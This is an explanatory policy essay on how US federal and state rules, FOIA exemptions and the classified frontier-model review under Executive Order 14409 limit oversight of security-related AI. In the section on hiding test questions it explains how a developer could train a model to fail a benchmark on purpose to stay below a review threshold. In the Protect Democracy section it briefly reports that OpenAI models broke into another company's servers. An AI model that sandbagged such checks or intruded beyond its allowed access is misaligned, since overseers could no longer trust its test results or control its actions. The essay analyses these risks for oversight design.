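From October 2024 to June 2026, the framework that accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) covered the excluded systems. It required the tests and yearly inventory described earlier. It also banned certain uses and set minimum practices for managing risk, as EPIC notes. The bans covered removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons and tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. Officials had to report any waiver of the minimum practices.

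The inventories and waiver reports went to officials within the executive branch, so the public saw little of them. But because the framework was public, a congressional committee or an inspector general knew which records should exist and could ask for them by name.

President Trump signed the replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on June 5, 2026. Its shorter list of forbidden uses bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since such surveillance was already illegal. EPIC also objects to a reference to the civil liberties of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional protections too.

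NSPM-11 contains a general order to test and evaluate AI, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. It does not name any independent body to receive the results. It never mentions Congress or inspectors general, although it cannot take away their oversight powers, which come from the Constitution and from statutes, respectively. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting and analyzing malfunctions and attacks, but does not use the phrase in any of its instructions.

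A lot therefore depends on the new governance policy, which must include "implementation and reporting requirements", and on the classified annex. The White House ordered both within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, along with an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The update was still pending on July 24, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), and there is little public sign that it or the governance policy has appeared since. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the annex exists yet.

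The delay matters because NSPM-11 rescinded the old framework immediately, without waiting for the new policy. Agencies presumably keep their internal rules until they rewrite them. But unless the new policy is already in force, the government-wide duty to list high-impact uses has lapsed, and the general instruction to test does not specify what records an agency must keep.

Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, view the memorandum more favorably than EPIC does. Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, takes it to mean that agencies will test a system before deployment, monitor it while it runs and be able to cut it off when it goes wrong. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change and approves of holding commanders responsible for how their units use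 AI. But he thinks this works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks, and he questions whether anyone trusts the current White House to do so.

Horowitz has a point about continuity, since under NSM-25, too, neither the public nor an independent overseer regularly received test results. The bigger loss is the published list of records agencies had to create.

### The autonomous weapons directive

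The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and reissued it in 2023. An order to update the directive did not suspend the existing version. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

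These duties are substantive and public, and they apply to some of the most dangerous exempt systems. But everyone who conducts the reviews or grants the waivers works for the department. Congress has since given itself partial visibility into this process. LawAI's list of AI measures in a recent defense authorization act includes a provision that requires the department to notify the congressional defense committees of autonomous weapons waivers.

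When the department reissued the directive, Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover science and technology work, Breaking Defense reported. It also does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so a model that breaks into networks would not need the senior review.

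Targeting software is a harder case. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. Under a narrower definition, a program that recommends targets could avoid the senior review because a human formally approves each target, even if that person nearly always agrees. Duties that do apply may also go unmet. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible AI plan by April 2026.

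### Redactions in state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer may make redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

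No official has to approve a redaction. The law does not give the state a routine right to read the original, although the five-year rule means a copy will exist if the attorney general investigates. A company could overuse the national security ground, but it would have to leave a visible trace each time, which is more than the EU's Act requires of an exempt system.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These documents are exempt from the state's public records law. The office can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to national security. Starting in 2027, the public gets an anonymized annual summary of the incident reports.

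SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activity of the federal government. A developer must therefore consider whether criminals could use its model for a devastating cyberattack, but not whether a federal agency could lawfully do similar damage with it. California may not have had much choice, because a state has little power to regulate federal military operations.

New York's legislature tried to give officials a clearer right of access. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a developer's safety protocol on request, "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers, starting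 in 2028. An audit could catch a company that uses a security redaction to hide embarrassing results, but only if the auditor sees the full text.

None of these laws can give a state official or auditor who lacks a federal clearance access to classified information. If a federal agency classifies what it learns about a frontier model, as may happen in testing under Executive Order 14409, the state may never learn that its own information is incomplete.

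### Who may learn what

The table shows which audiences each regime entitles to information about a security use or the model behind it. It leaves out general powers, such as a legislature's power to summon officials. "Overseer" includes civilian regulators without clearances. White House officials appear separately because, like OMB, they are not independent of the president.

| Regime | Existence | Rules that bind it | Test results | Incidents | Enforcement |
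|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, system used only for security | Nobody | The Act sets none | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| EU AI Act, commercial model inside such a system | Public and overseer, for the model only | Public | Overseer, for the most advanced models | Overseer, for the most advanced models | Overseer |
| Council of Europe convention, defense and national security | Each state decides | Public can read the human rights conditions for national security | Each state decides | Each state decides | Courts, under other human rights law |
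| OMB's M-25-21, national security systems | Nobody | The memorandum sets none | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| NSM-25 and its framework (rescinded) | Chain of command and White House, for high-impact uses | Public | Chain of command | Chain of command | Chain of command, including for waivers |
| NSPM-11 | Depends on the new policy | Public in part; the annex only for people with clearance | Chain of command | No stated duty | White House, for exceptions to contract terminations |
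| Directive 3000.09 | Chain of command, for weapons that need senior review | Public | Chain of command | Chain of command | Chain of command; legislature, for waivers |
| California's SB 53, frontier models | Public | Public, with redactions | Public, in summary and with redactions | Overseer; legislature if the state passes reports on; public in an anonymized summary | Public, through court cases |

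## The record of security exemptions in freedom of information law

The rules on military AI are too new to have much of a record, but the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has had a security exemption since Congress passed it in 1966. Decades of lawsuits and statistics show how agencies use such exemptions and how often anyone overrules their decisions. FOIA's exemptions let agencies withhold information from the public but give them no authority to withhold it from Congress.

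### How a request works

In March 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for records on how the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, uses AI. The ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) describes how the agencies responded. A request goes through these steps:

1. The requester describes the records. Anyone may ask, without giving a reason, but only for records that already exist. The ACLU asked for an inspector general report from October 2022, an AI roadmap, a five-year plan, a 60-day study of generative AI, and any assessments of risks to privacy and civil rights. NSA officials had mentioned several of these in public.
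2. The agency has 20 working days to respond, or 30 in unusual circumstances. A requester with an urgent need can ask to jump the queue. NSA refused to let the ACLU do so and rejected its appeal. The Defense Department's inspector general put the request in the faster queue but warned that the answer might still be late.
3. The agency searches for the records and decides, passage by passage, what to withhold. It must release any "reasonably segregable" part, meaning whatever is left once it has blacked out the exempt passages.
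4. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can go straight to court.

The ACLU sued on April 25, 2024, seven weeks after its request. None of the three agencies it had asked, including the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, had released anything.

### Classified records, protected records and Glomar responses

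Agencies rely mostly on two of FOIA's nine exemptions in intelligence cases. One is Exemption 1, which covers classified records. To use it, an agency must show that the information meets the standards of the presidential order on classification. An agency can classify a document after someone requests it, if a senior official takes part in the decision and the government has not already released the document.

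Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. That statute must either leave the agency no choice about withholding or specify what kind of information it may withhold. Some are very broad. A 1959 law protects any information about NSA's activities, and NSA does not have to show that a release would do harm. NSA could therefore withhold an unclassified report on one of its failed AI projects even if an enemy would learn nothing from it.

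Sometimes an agency will not say whether it has the requested records. This is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. In the 1970s a journalist asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the news, and the agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any. There is a good reason to allow such responses. If someone asks for records on an AI system that reads a particular country's encrypted messages, confirming that there are records would reveal that the system exists, even if the agency withheld them.

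The drawback is that a Glomar response can keep a secret deep, in Pozen's sense. The response works only if the government has kept quiet about the subject. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had any records on drone strikes, because officials had already spoken publicly about the agency's interest in them. The ACLU's request to NSA used this principle by naming documents that officials had boasted about. NSA could hardly deny that its roadmap existed, though it could still withhold the contents.

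A FOIA lawsuit can get the requester a timetable and an explanation of what the agency is withholding, but the requester would still have to overcome both Exemption 1 and the 1959 law to obtain the substance of NSA's documents.

Independent overseers had much better access. The inspectors general of NSA and the Defense Department had jointly evaluated NSA's use of AI in intercepting communications. According to the ACLU, they found basic gaps in how the agency tracks its AI capabilities. This is some evidence against the claim that exempt systems get no independent scrutiny. But the public could not read their report or find out whether NSA had fixed the gaps.

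### Why judges usually defer

On paper, judges have a lot of power over these decisions. FOIA requires them to review a refusal *de novo*, meaning without presuming that the agency was right. The agency has the burden of proof, and the judge may read the documents in private. In 1973, in a case about reports on an underground nuclear test in Alaska, the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not question whether a record was properly classified. Congress gave judges the power to read classified records in private the next year, over President Ford's veto.

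Judges rarely order the release of information that an agency says is classified. The agency usually submits a sworn statement from an official, along with a list that matches each withheld passage to an exemption. The judge gives the statement substantial weight, as Congress's report on the 1974 amendments recommended. If the statement is detailed, plausible and free of signs of bad faith, the agency normally wins, often without the judge reading the withheld documents.

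Judges have understandable reasons to defer. They know less than intelligence officers about what an enemy could piece together from scattered facts. They can't undo a mistaken release, which might get someone killed, and a mistaken refusal seldom comes to light. The requester's lawyer usually can't see the documents either, so nobody in the courtroom can contradict the official. Courts have shown the same deference outside FOIA, most famously in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case about a secret Air Force accident report.

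An agency's success in court is therefore weak evidence that a secret was justified. It shows that an official gave a plausible reason, which is a much weaker standard than agreement from an independent expert who has read the document.

### Milner and the explosion maps

Judges defer less when the question is what a statute means. Glen Milner lived in the Puget Sound area of Washington State, where the Navy stores munitions at a depot on Indian Island. In 2003 and 2004 Milner requested data and maps showing how far the effects of an explosion there would reach. The Navy uses this information to space out the munitions so that one explosion doesn't set off another. The maps would also show people nearby whether they live within range.

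The Navy refused, arguing that the maps would help someone attack the depot. It had not classified them, so it could not use Exemption 1 and relied instead on Exemption 2, which covers matters "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency." That wording suggests rules about matters like parking and sick leave. In a 1981 case about a training manual for federal firearms agents, an appeals court had stretched it to cover internal records whose release would help people get around the law. Agencies had relied on this broad version, which lawyers called "High 2," for 30 years. Milner lost in the district court and again on appeal.

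In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court reversed those decisions by 8 to 1. Writing for the Court, Justice Elena Kagan read "personnel" in the ordinary sense of human resources, such as hiring, discipline and pay. The maps were about how explosives behave. The Navy argued that they also told its personnel how to store munitions, but the Court thought this argument would make almost any government record a personnel record, since agencies do everything through their employees.

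The Court accepted that the Navy had a strong interest in protecting the maps. It said the Navy could instead classify them, try an exemption for law enforcement records, or ask Congress for a new statute.

Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, pointed out that classifying information about a dangerous site makes it harder to share with local firefighters and police, who typically have no clearance. A narrow FOIA exemption can therefore backfire if it leads an agency to classify a record it would otherwise have only withheld. The public still cannot see the record, and some of the people responsible for safety lose access to it.

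### Section 130e

Congress passed a new statute before the end of 2011. Section 130e of Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces, lets the secretary of defense exempt "critical infrastructure security information" from FOIA. The term covers unclassified information that would reveal vulnerabilities in military infrastructure whose exploitation would probably cause significant disruption or damage. The definition explicitly includes explosives safety information, so it covers maps like the ones Milner wanted.

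Section 130e has a safeguard that Exemption 1 lacks. The secretary must find in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the interest in preventing it, and the public can request the finding and the reasons for it. An official who wants to withhold a blast map must therefore consider the people who live nearby, although that official works for the department that owns the explosives.

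According to *45 Organizations Urge Congress*, a letter published by the Project On Government Oversight, the Pentagon had sought some form of exemption for unclassified military tactics, techniques and procedures seven times since 2011. The signatories saw the seventh attempt, for the 2022 defense bill, as an effort to undo *Milner*. They also wrote that Pentagon representatives had admitted in earlier years that FOIA had never forced them to release anything the exemption would have covered.

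### The Pentagon's 2026 proposal

On June 25, 2026, the department sent Congress a broader version of section 130e. The draft of section 130f, *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain national security information*, would let the secretary exempt information that meets three conditions:

- It is controlled unclassified information (CUI).
- It is "Department of Defense national security information." This means national defense information that someone has determined needs protection, and that would reveal vulnerabilities in defense operations or programs. Exploiting those vulnerabilities must be likely to cause significant disruption or damage.
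- The public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the harm to the department.

The main change is from infrastructure to "operations or programs," which could include almost anything the department does. The Pentagon says it wants the change for consistency, since statutes already protect some categories of CUI but not others. It argues that a uniform rule would be simpler and would keep adversaries from learning about weaknesses. It adds that the weighing test would protect the public's right to hold the government accountable.

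Section 130f would also override state public records laws, and the draft is stricter here than at the federal level. A state or local government could not release information that the secretary had designated as both CUI and national security information, even if the secretary had never weighed the public interest in it. For example, if the Pentagon shared its evaluation of an AI model with California's emergency office, the designation alone would stop the state from publishing the evaluation.

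About 40 organizations and individuals signed a letter to Congress in July, *Coalition opposition to the Defense Department's proposal to exempt controlled unclassified information* (2026). They argued that the existing exemptions are enough because the department can classify dangerous information. They objected that the defense secretary would decide where the public interest lies, and that people would have to file a second request to learn why the department had denied the first. They noted that under President Obama's order on controlled unclassified information, the label has no bearing on whether a law requires disclosure.

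The Reporters Committee's *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency* adds that classification rules forbid withholding information to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment, whereas section 130f has no such ban. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that agencies generally have to consider releasing classified records after 25 years, but that CUI has no expiration date.

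Some of the criticism goes too far. Harper describes the proposal as covering all CUI, and the coalition's letter calls it a blanket exemption. A report on mold in military housing is CUI, but the exemption probably wouldn't cover it, because it would be hard to argue that an enemy could exploit the mold to disrupt operations. The coalition also says the proposal would limit congressional oversight, but it changes only what the public and state governments can release or obtain.

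The more serious concern is who would enforce the limits. The Reporters Committee reads the draft as letting the secretary satisfy all three conditions just by saying they are met. That may be too pessimistic, since a judge could still ask whether a record fits the definition of a vulnerability. But judges would probably defer to the secretary on that question, and even more on whether the harm outweighs the public interest.

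Breyer's point about firefighters also gives the Pentagon a better argument than the one it made. If the department would otherwise classify the records, as the coalition suggests, section 130f would at least keep them available to auditors, legislative staff and state officials without clearances. It is unclear whether the exemption would reduce classification, because the draft doesn't require the department to classify less.

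### Would an AI evaluation report qualify?

Take the drone-footage model from the earlier netting example, and suppose the Army writes an unclassified report on its tests. The report would probably be CUI, because technical information with a military use is one of the standard categories. Whether the other conditions are met depends on the finding:

| Finding in the report | Does it reveal a vulnerability? | Likely result under section 130f |
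|---|---|---|
| A certain kind of netting hides trucks from the model | Yes, and an enemy could use it at once | Exempt |
| The model misses 12% of vehicles overall | Perhaps, though it does not tell an enemy how to hide | Could go either way |
| The model often mistakes ambulances for troop carriers | Perhaps, if an enemy could use the confusion | Depends on how the secretary weighs the danger to civilians |
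| Nobody tested the model at night | Perhaps, since an enemy could move at night | Could go either way, despite a strong public interest |
| The contractor delivered the model six months late | No | Not exempt under this section |

The secretary could withhold details of the netting but would still have to release details of the contractor's delay, because the exemption applies to information and the duty to release separable parts would remain. The middle three rows are the most worrying. An enemy might exploit almost any safety defect in a weapon, so a test based on vulnerability cannot separate safety information from security information.

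The Army could already withhold some of the report. An older statute protects technical data that a company would need a license to export, Exemption 4 protects contractors' confidential business information, and Exemption 5 protects internal advice. Section 130f would matter most for findings these provisions don't cover, such as gaps in testing or in how soldiers monitor the model, which are also useful to anyone checking whether the Army is careful.

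The draft may also have a technical flaw. Since 2009, a new statute has had to cite Exemption 3's paragraph, section 552(b)(3), to authorize withholding under that exemption. Section 130e does so, but the draft of section 130f cites only section 552. A requester could raise the omission in court, although Congress could easily fix it.

### The 2027 defense bill

The Pentagon wanted Congress to put section 130f in the annual defense authorization bill. Both armed services committees had reported their bills on June 15, ten days before the proposal arrived. As reported, neither the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) nor the U.S. Senate's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026) listed a new FOIA exemption among its general provisions.

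The House passed its bill by 216 to 212 on July 22. Earlier that month, Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war with Iran, an unrelated issue, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. On September 18, POGO reported that the two chambers were about to start negotiating a final text.

Section 130f could still enter the bill at that stage, but there is no public sign that Congress has adopted it. The coalition had sent its letters to the armed services committees. EPIC (2026) reported that the letters also went to the House Oversight and Senate Judiciary committees, which are responsible for FOIA. The signatories want those two committees to handle any change to the law. Negotiators on a large defense bill are less likely to give such a change much attention.

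### What the Pentagon's numbers show

The Defense Department took an average of more than 260 days to answer complex FOIA requests last year, over 30% longer than the year before, according to government data cited by the Reporters Committee. It granted fewer than 17% of requests in full. Harper found that the oldest pending request was nearly 4,400 days old, or about 12 years.

The delays alone make FOIA a poor way for the public to oversee AI. An evaluation that arrives after 260 days may describe a model the military has already replaced. A requester who has to sue will wait longer.

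The 17% figure counts only requests granted in full, so it does not mean that the department refused the other 83%. Some requests end because there are no records, the requester gives up, or another agency has the documents. In other cases the department releases hundreds of pages with one soldier's phone number blacked out, which counts as a partial grant. A low full-grant rate could come from privacy redactions, poor record-keeping or security claims.

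Measuring the effect of security exemptions requires knowing how often the department cites them, how much text it removes, and how civilian agencies respond to similar requests.

### What appeals reveal about overclassification

A better test of whether agencies classify too much is to have someone else with a clearance read the same document. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) does this. Its members come from the Defense, State and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the president's national security staff. A person can ask an agency to review whether a document still needs to be classified, appeal within the agency if it refuses, and then appeal to the panel.

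The panel often disagrees with the agency. In its first two decades, it released at least some additional text in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the documents it decided, even though most of its members represent agencies that classify information themselves. Judges, who know less about the subject and usually rely on the agency's statement, overrule agencies far less often. This difference suggests that many weak secrecy claims survive in court because judges defer to the agency, although the courts and the panel may review different kinds of documents.

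Appeals are a selected sample, so they don't show that two-thirds of all classified information should be public. People appeal when they think they can win, and they can only request documents they have some reason to believe exist. Suppose an agency keeps 10,000 documents classified after review, requesters appeal 100 of them, and the panel releases something from 70. The agency was wrong about at least 70 documents, or 0.7% of the total. If it was also wrong about every document that nobody appealed, the share would be 99.7%. The appeals cannot show where the true share falls between those figures.

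A document counts as a success for the requester even if the panel releases one paragraph out of 50 pages. Many of the documents are also decades old, so the panel may be releasing information that the agency reasonably classified at first but kept secret for too long. The panel might be less willing to release an evaluation of an AI model in current use.

A random sample of classified documents, reviewed by people from outside the agency that classified them, would give a much better estimate. Without one, the best evidence may be what officials say about their own system. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, Lawrence and Vincent (2026) describe an October 2026 memo that blames outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers the Pentagon's mission. The department plans to use AI to help manage the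 process. If the AI is trained on officials' past decisions, it could reproduce their overclassification.

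## Classified testing of frontier AI models

Most FOIA disputes over security concern the government's own activities. In 2026 the White House extended similar secrecy to its review of commercial AI models, which hospitals, banks and the public also use.

The government has a good reason to examine these models early. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help companies fix them or criminals exploit them, and an intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks should be better than most at judging that skill. But if the review is secret, customers can't tell how thorough it was.

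### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark tests how well an AI model can hack. Officials must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. Officials may share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

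The order does not classify the framework, under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help officials choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure

The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often count them back from public release instead. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq.

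The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was conducting any oversight of AI models, saying that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation.

Developers may not feel free to refuse, however. On June 12, the Commerce Department's export control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau had never before used its export powers to control access to an AI model, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming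 models to partners the government had vetted. Both episodes preceded the framework, but they might make a company hesitate to decline an invitation.

The order adds a check on AI companies but not on the government's reviewers, since it names no inspector general, congressional committee or other independent body to receive the test results. NSA is independent of the companies, but it answers to the president and has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. Its inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees can still investigate on their own authority.

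### A finished framework that few people have read

On August 3 an official announced that the White House's AI framework was complete but would not describe it or say who had seen it. The official told reporters that some things might be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

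The next day, officials met with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft to discuss the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Most of what the public knows comes from people familiar with that meeting. They told reporters that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. One of them said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

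According to Nolan, developers are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. Each model should then stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited access for the company's own employees. This could improve safety, because companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can examine them. The review does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but officials told companies they might add them later (Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*).

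The secrecy drew objections from people who otherwise disagree about AI regulation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller labs worried that customers would prefer models that seemed to have government approval. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that, according to industry figures, companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

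On September 9, more than two dozen organizations asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was signed by groups including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but wanted it to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that Congress needs full access to the framework while it writes its own AI rules.

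The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons. Mitchell reports two defenses of the secrecy: national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. The second is fairly weak, since agencies often publish drafts and revise them.

A commentary in Semafor offers a better defense, arguing that there "isn't a ball to hide yet" because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and private companies know more about AI safety than the government does. On this view, the review is mainly meant to give officials a head start on new hacking capabilities, which they would reasonably want to keep private. This may well be true, and it makes the secrecy look less sinister. But if the review can't establish that a model is safe, customers should know that before they treat the review as an endorsement.

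### Hiding the questions and hiding the rules

Separating the secrecy of the benchmark from the secrecy of the program resolves much of the dispute. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works."

The argument for secret test questions is unusually strong here. Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, and the worry is that they will train their models on the questions. But a developer that wants to avoid government review would prefer a low score on this test. If it knew the questions, it could train its model to fail them without making it worse at hacking real systems, and if it knew the threshold, it could aim for a score slightly below it.

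Other parts of the program are less sensitive:

| Information | What a hostile reader might gain | What outsiders cannot check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | A way to make a model fail on purpose, and a guide to the attacks NSA worries about | Whether the tests measure real hacking ability |
| Threshold | A score to stay below | Whether officials treat companies alike |
| Trusted partners | A list of places to steal the model from | Whether officials favor their friends |
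| Procedure for reviews | Very little | How long reviews take and whether a company can contest a decision |
| Legal authority | Nothing obvious | Whether the government may do this at all |

Whether to name the partners is the hardest question, because there are good reasons both to publish their names and to withhold them. One compromise would be to publish the criteria for choosing partners and let an overseer with a security clearance check the list against those criteria.

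### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent essentially the same FOIA request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part, and the legal authority for the framework. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government had set up under the order to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The request did not cover the classified benchmark or threshold, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

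The agencies had ten days to decide whether to speed up the request. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. The Treasury and the export bureau missed the deadline, and the science office asked Protect Democracy to resend the request by another route.

Protect Democracy sued on September 1. It asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and, by September 30, to hand over the records or justify withholding them. Its lawyers argued that delay would make the records useless, because developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months. They added that outside researchers could not tell whether the secret review tests for the kind of behavior seen in July, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers.

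The science office soon released 132 pages, with nearly everything blacked out. The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

In a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement that month. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer had been expecting a production schedule, which would normally require agencies to respond by a set date but still allow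 them to claim exemptions.

They claimed four. On October 30 the cyber director's office answered for all the defendants that they had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index that came with the letter:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government withheld it under Exemption 1 (classified records), Exemption 3 (records that another statute protects) and Exemption 5 (internal advice and other privileged records). The other statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.
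- For the legal authority, the government cited a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which it withheld under Exemption 5.
- Another 28 records are messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners. The government withheld these under Exemptions 1 and 3, and also under Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information. It explained that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists.

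The index listed no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE.

The business argument for withholding the customer lists is plausible, but the claims about the framework are harder to accept. The government cited Exemption 1, yet in August a White House official had spoken as though the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been careless. A judge could ask who classified the framework and when, and why the government could not release a single sentence of it, given that the president's published order describes its main features.

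Exemption 5 mostly protects advice that officials receive before a decision, but the framework appears to be the decision itself. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate FOIA request, told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". The government also invokes a privilege for presidential communications, which might help it if the president or close advisers used the document. The government has a stronger claim for withholding the draft order, because it is a draft. But if a draft is the only record of the program's legal basis, the agencies may never have written down a final explanation.

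Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of November 6, and there has been no public sign of one since. The lawsuit has made the secret shallower, in Pozen's sense, because the public now knows the framework's title, date and length, but not its rules. Because judges readily defer to the government on classification, Protect Democracy may have a better chance of getting separable passages than the whole document.

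FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress, but Protect Democracy alleged in September that Congress had not seen the rules either. If that is still true, it is a more serious gap in oversight than the FOIA refusal, because members of the intelligence committees could read even the classified parts without making them public.

### Testing at the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department has a parallel testing program at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* describes CAISI as the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

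CAISI's original job was to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that matter for national security, including hacking. In late 2024 its predecessor and the British government's AI safety institute published reports on Anthropic and OpenAI models they had tested before release. In 2025 CAISI published a detailed and unflattering evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. These reports included results from hacking tests, so a government can evidently publish scores without helping attackers much.

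But CAISI does not routinely publish what it finds when it tests American models before their release. The public learns of those findings mostly through what developers choose to include in their own reports. Commercial confidentiality may explain this as well as security does, since companies submit unreleased models voluntarily and could stop. A fair comparison therefore sets NSA's secret tests against a civilian program that is itself only partly open.

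The relationship between the two programs is unclear. The executive order gives NIST a consulting role in the classified benchmark, but the public cannot tell whether CAISI's staff help run the tests. In Congress, Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put civilians in charge of federal oversight of frontier models. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would instead make NSA's review mandatory, with penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A mandatory review would cover companies that now decline to take part, but it would also make NSA's lack of outside scrutiny matter more.

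### Secret flaws in encryption

Events in December 2026 were a much better argument for secrecy than the framework is. On December 2, NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. But NSA also put out its own notice that day, which described the discoveries as a "significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive data, as The Rupture Brief reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

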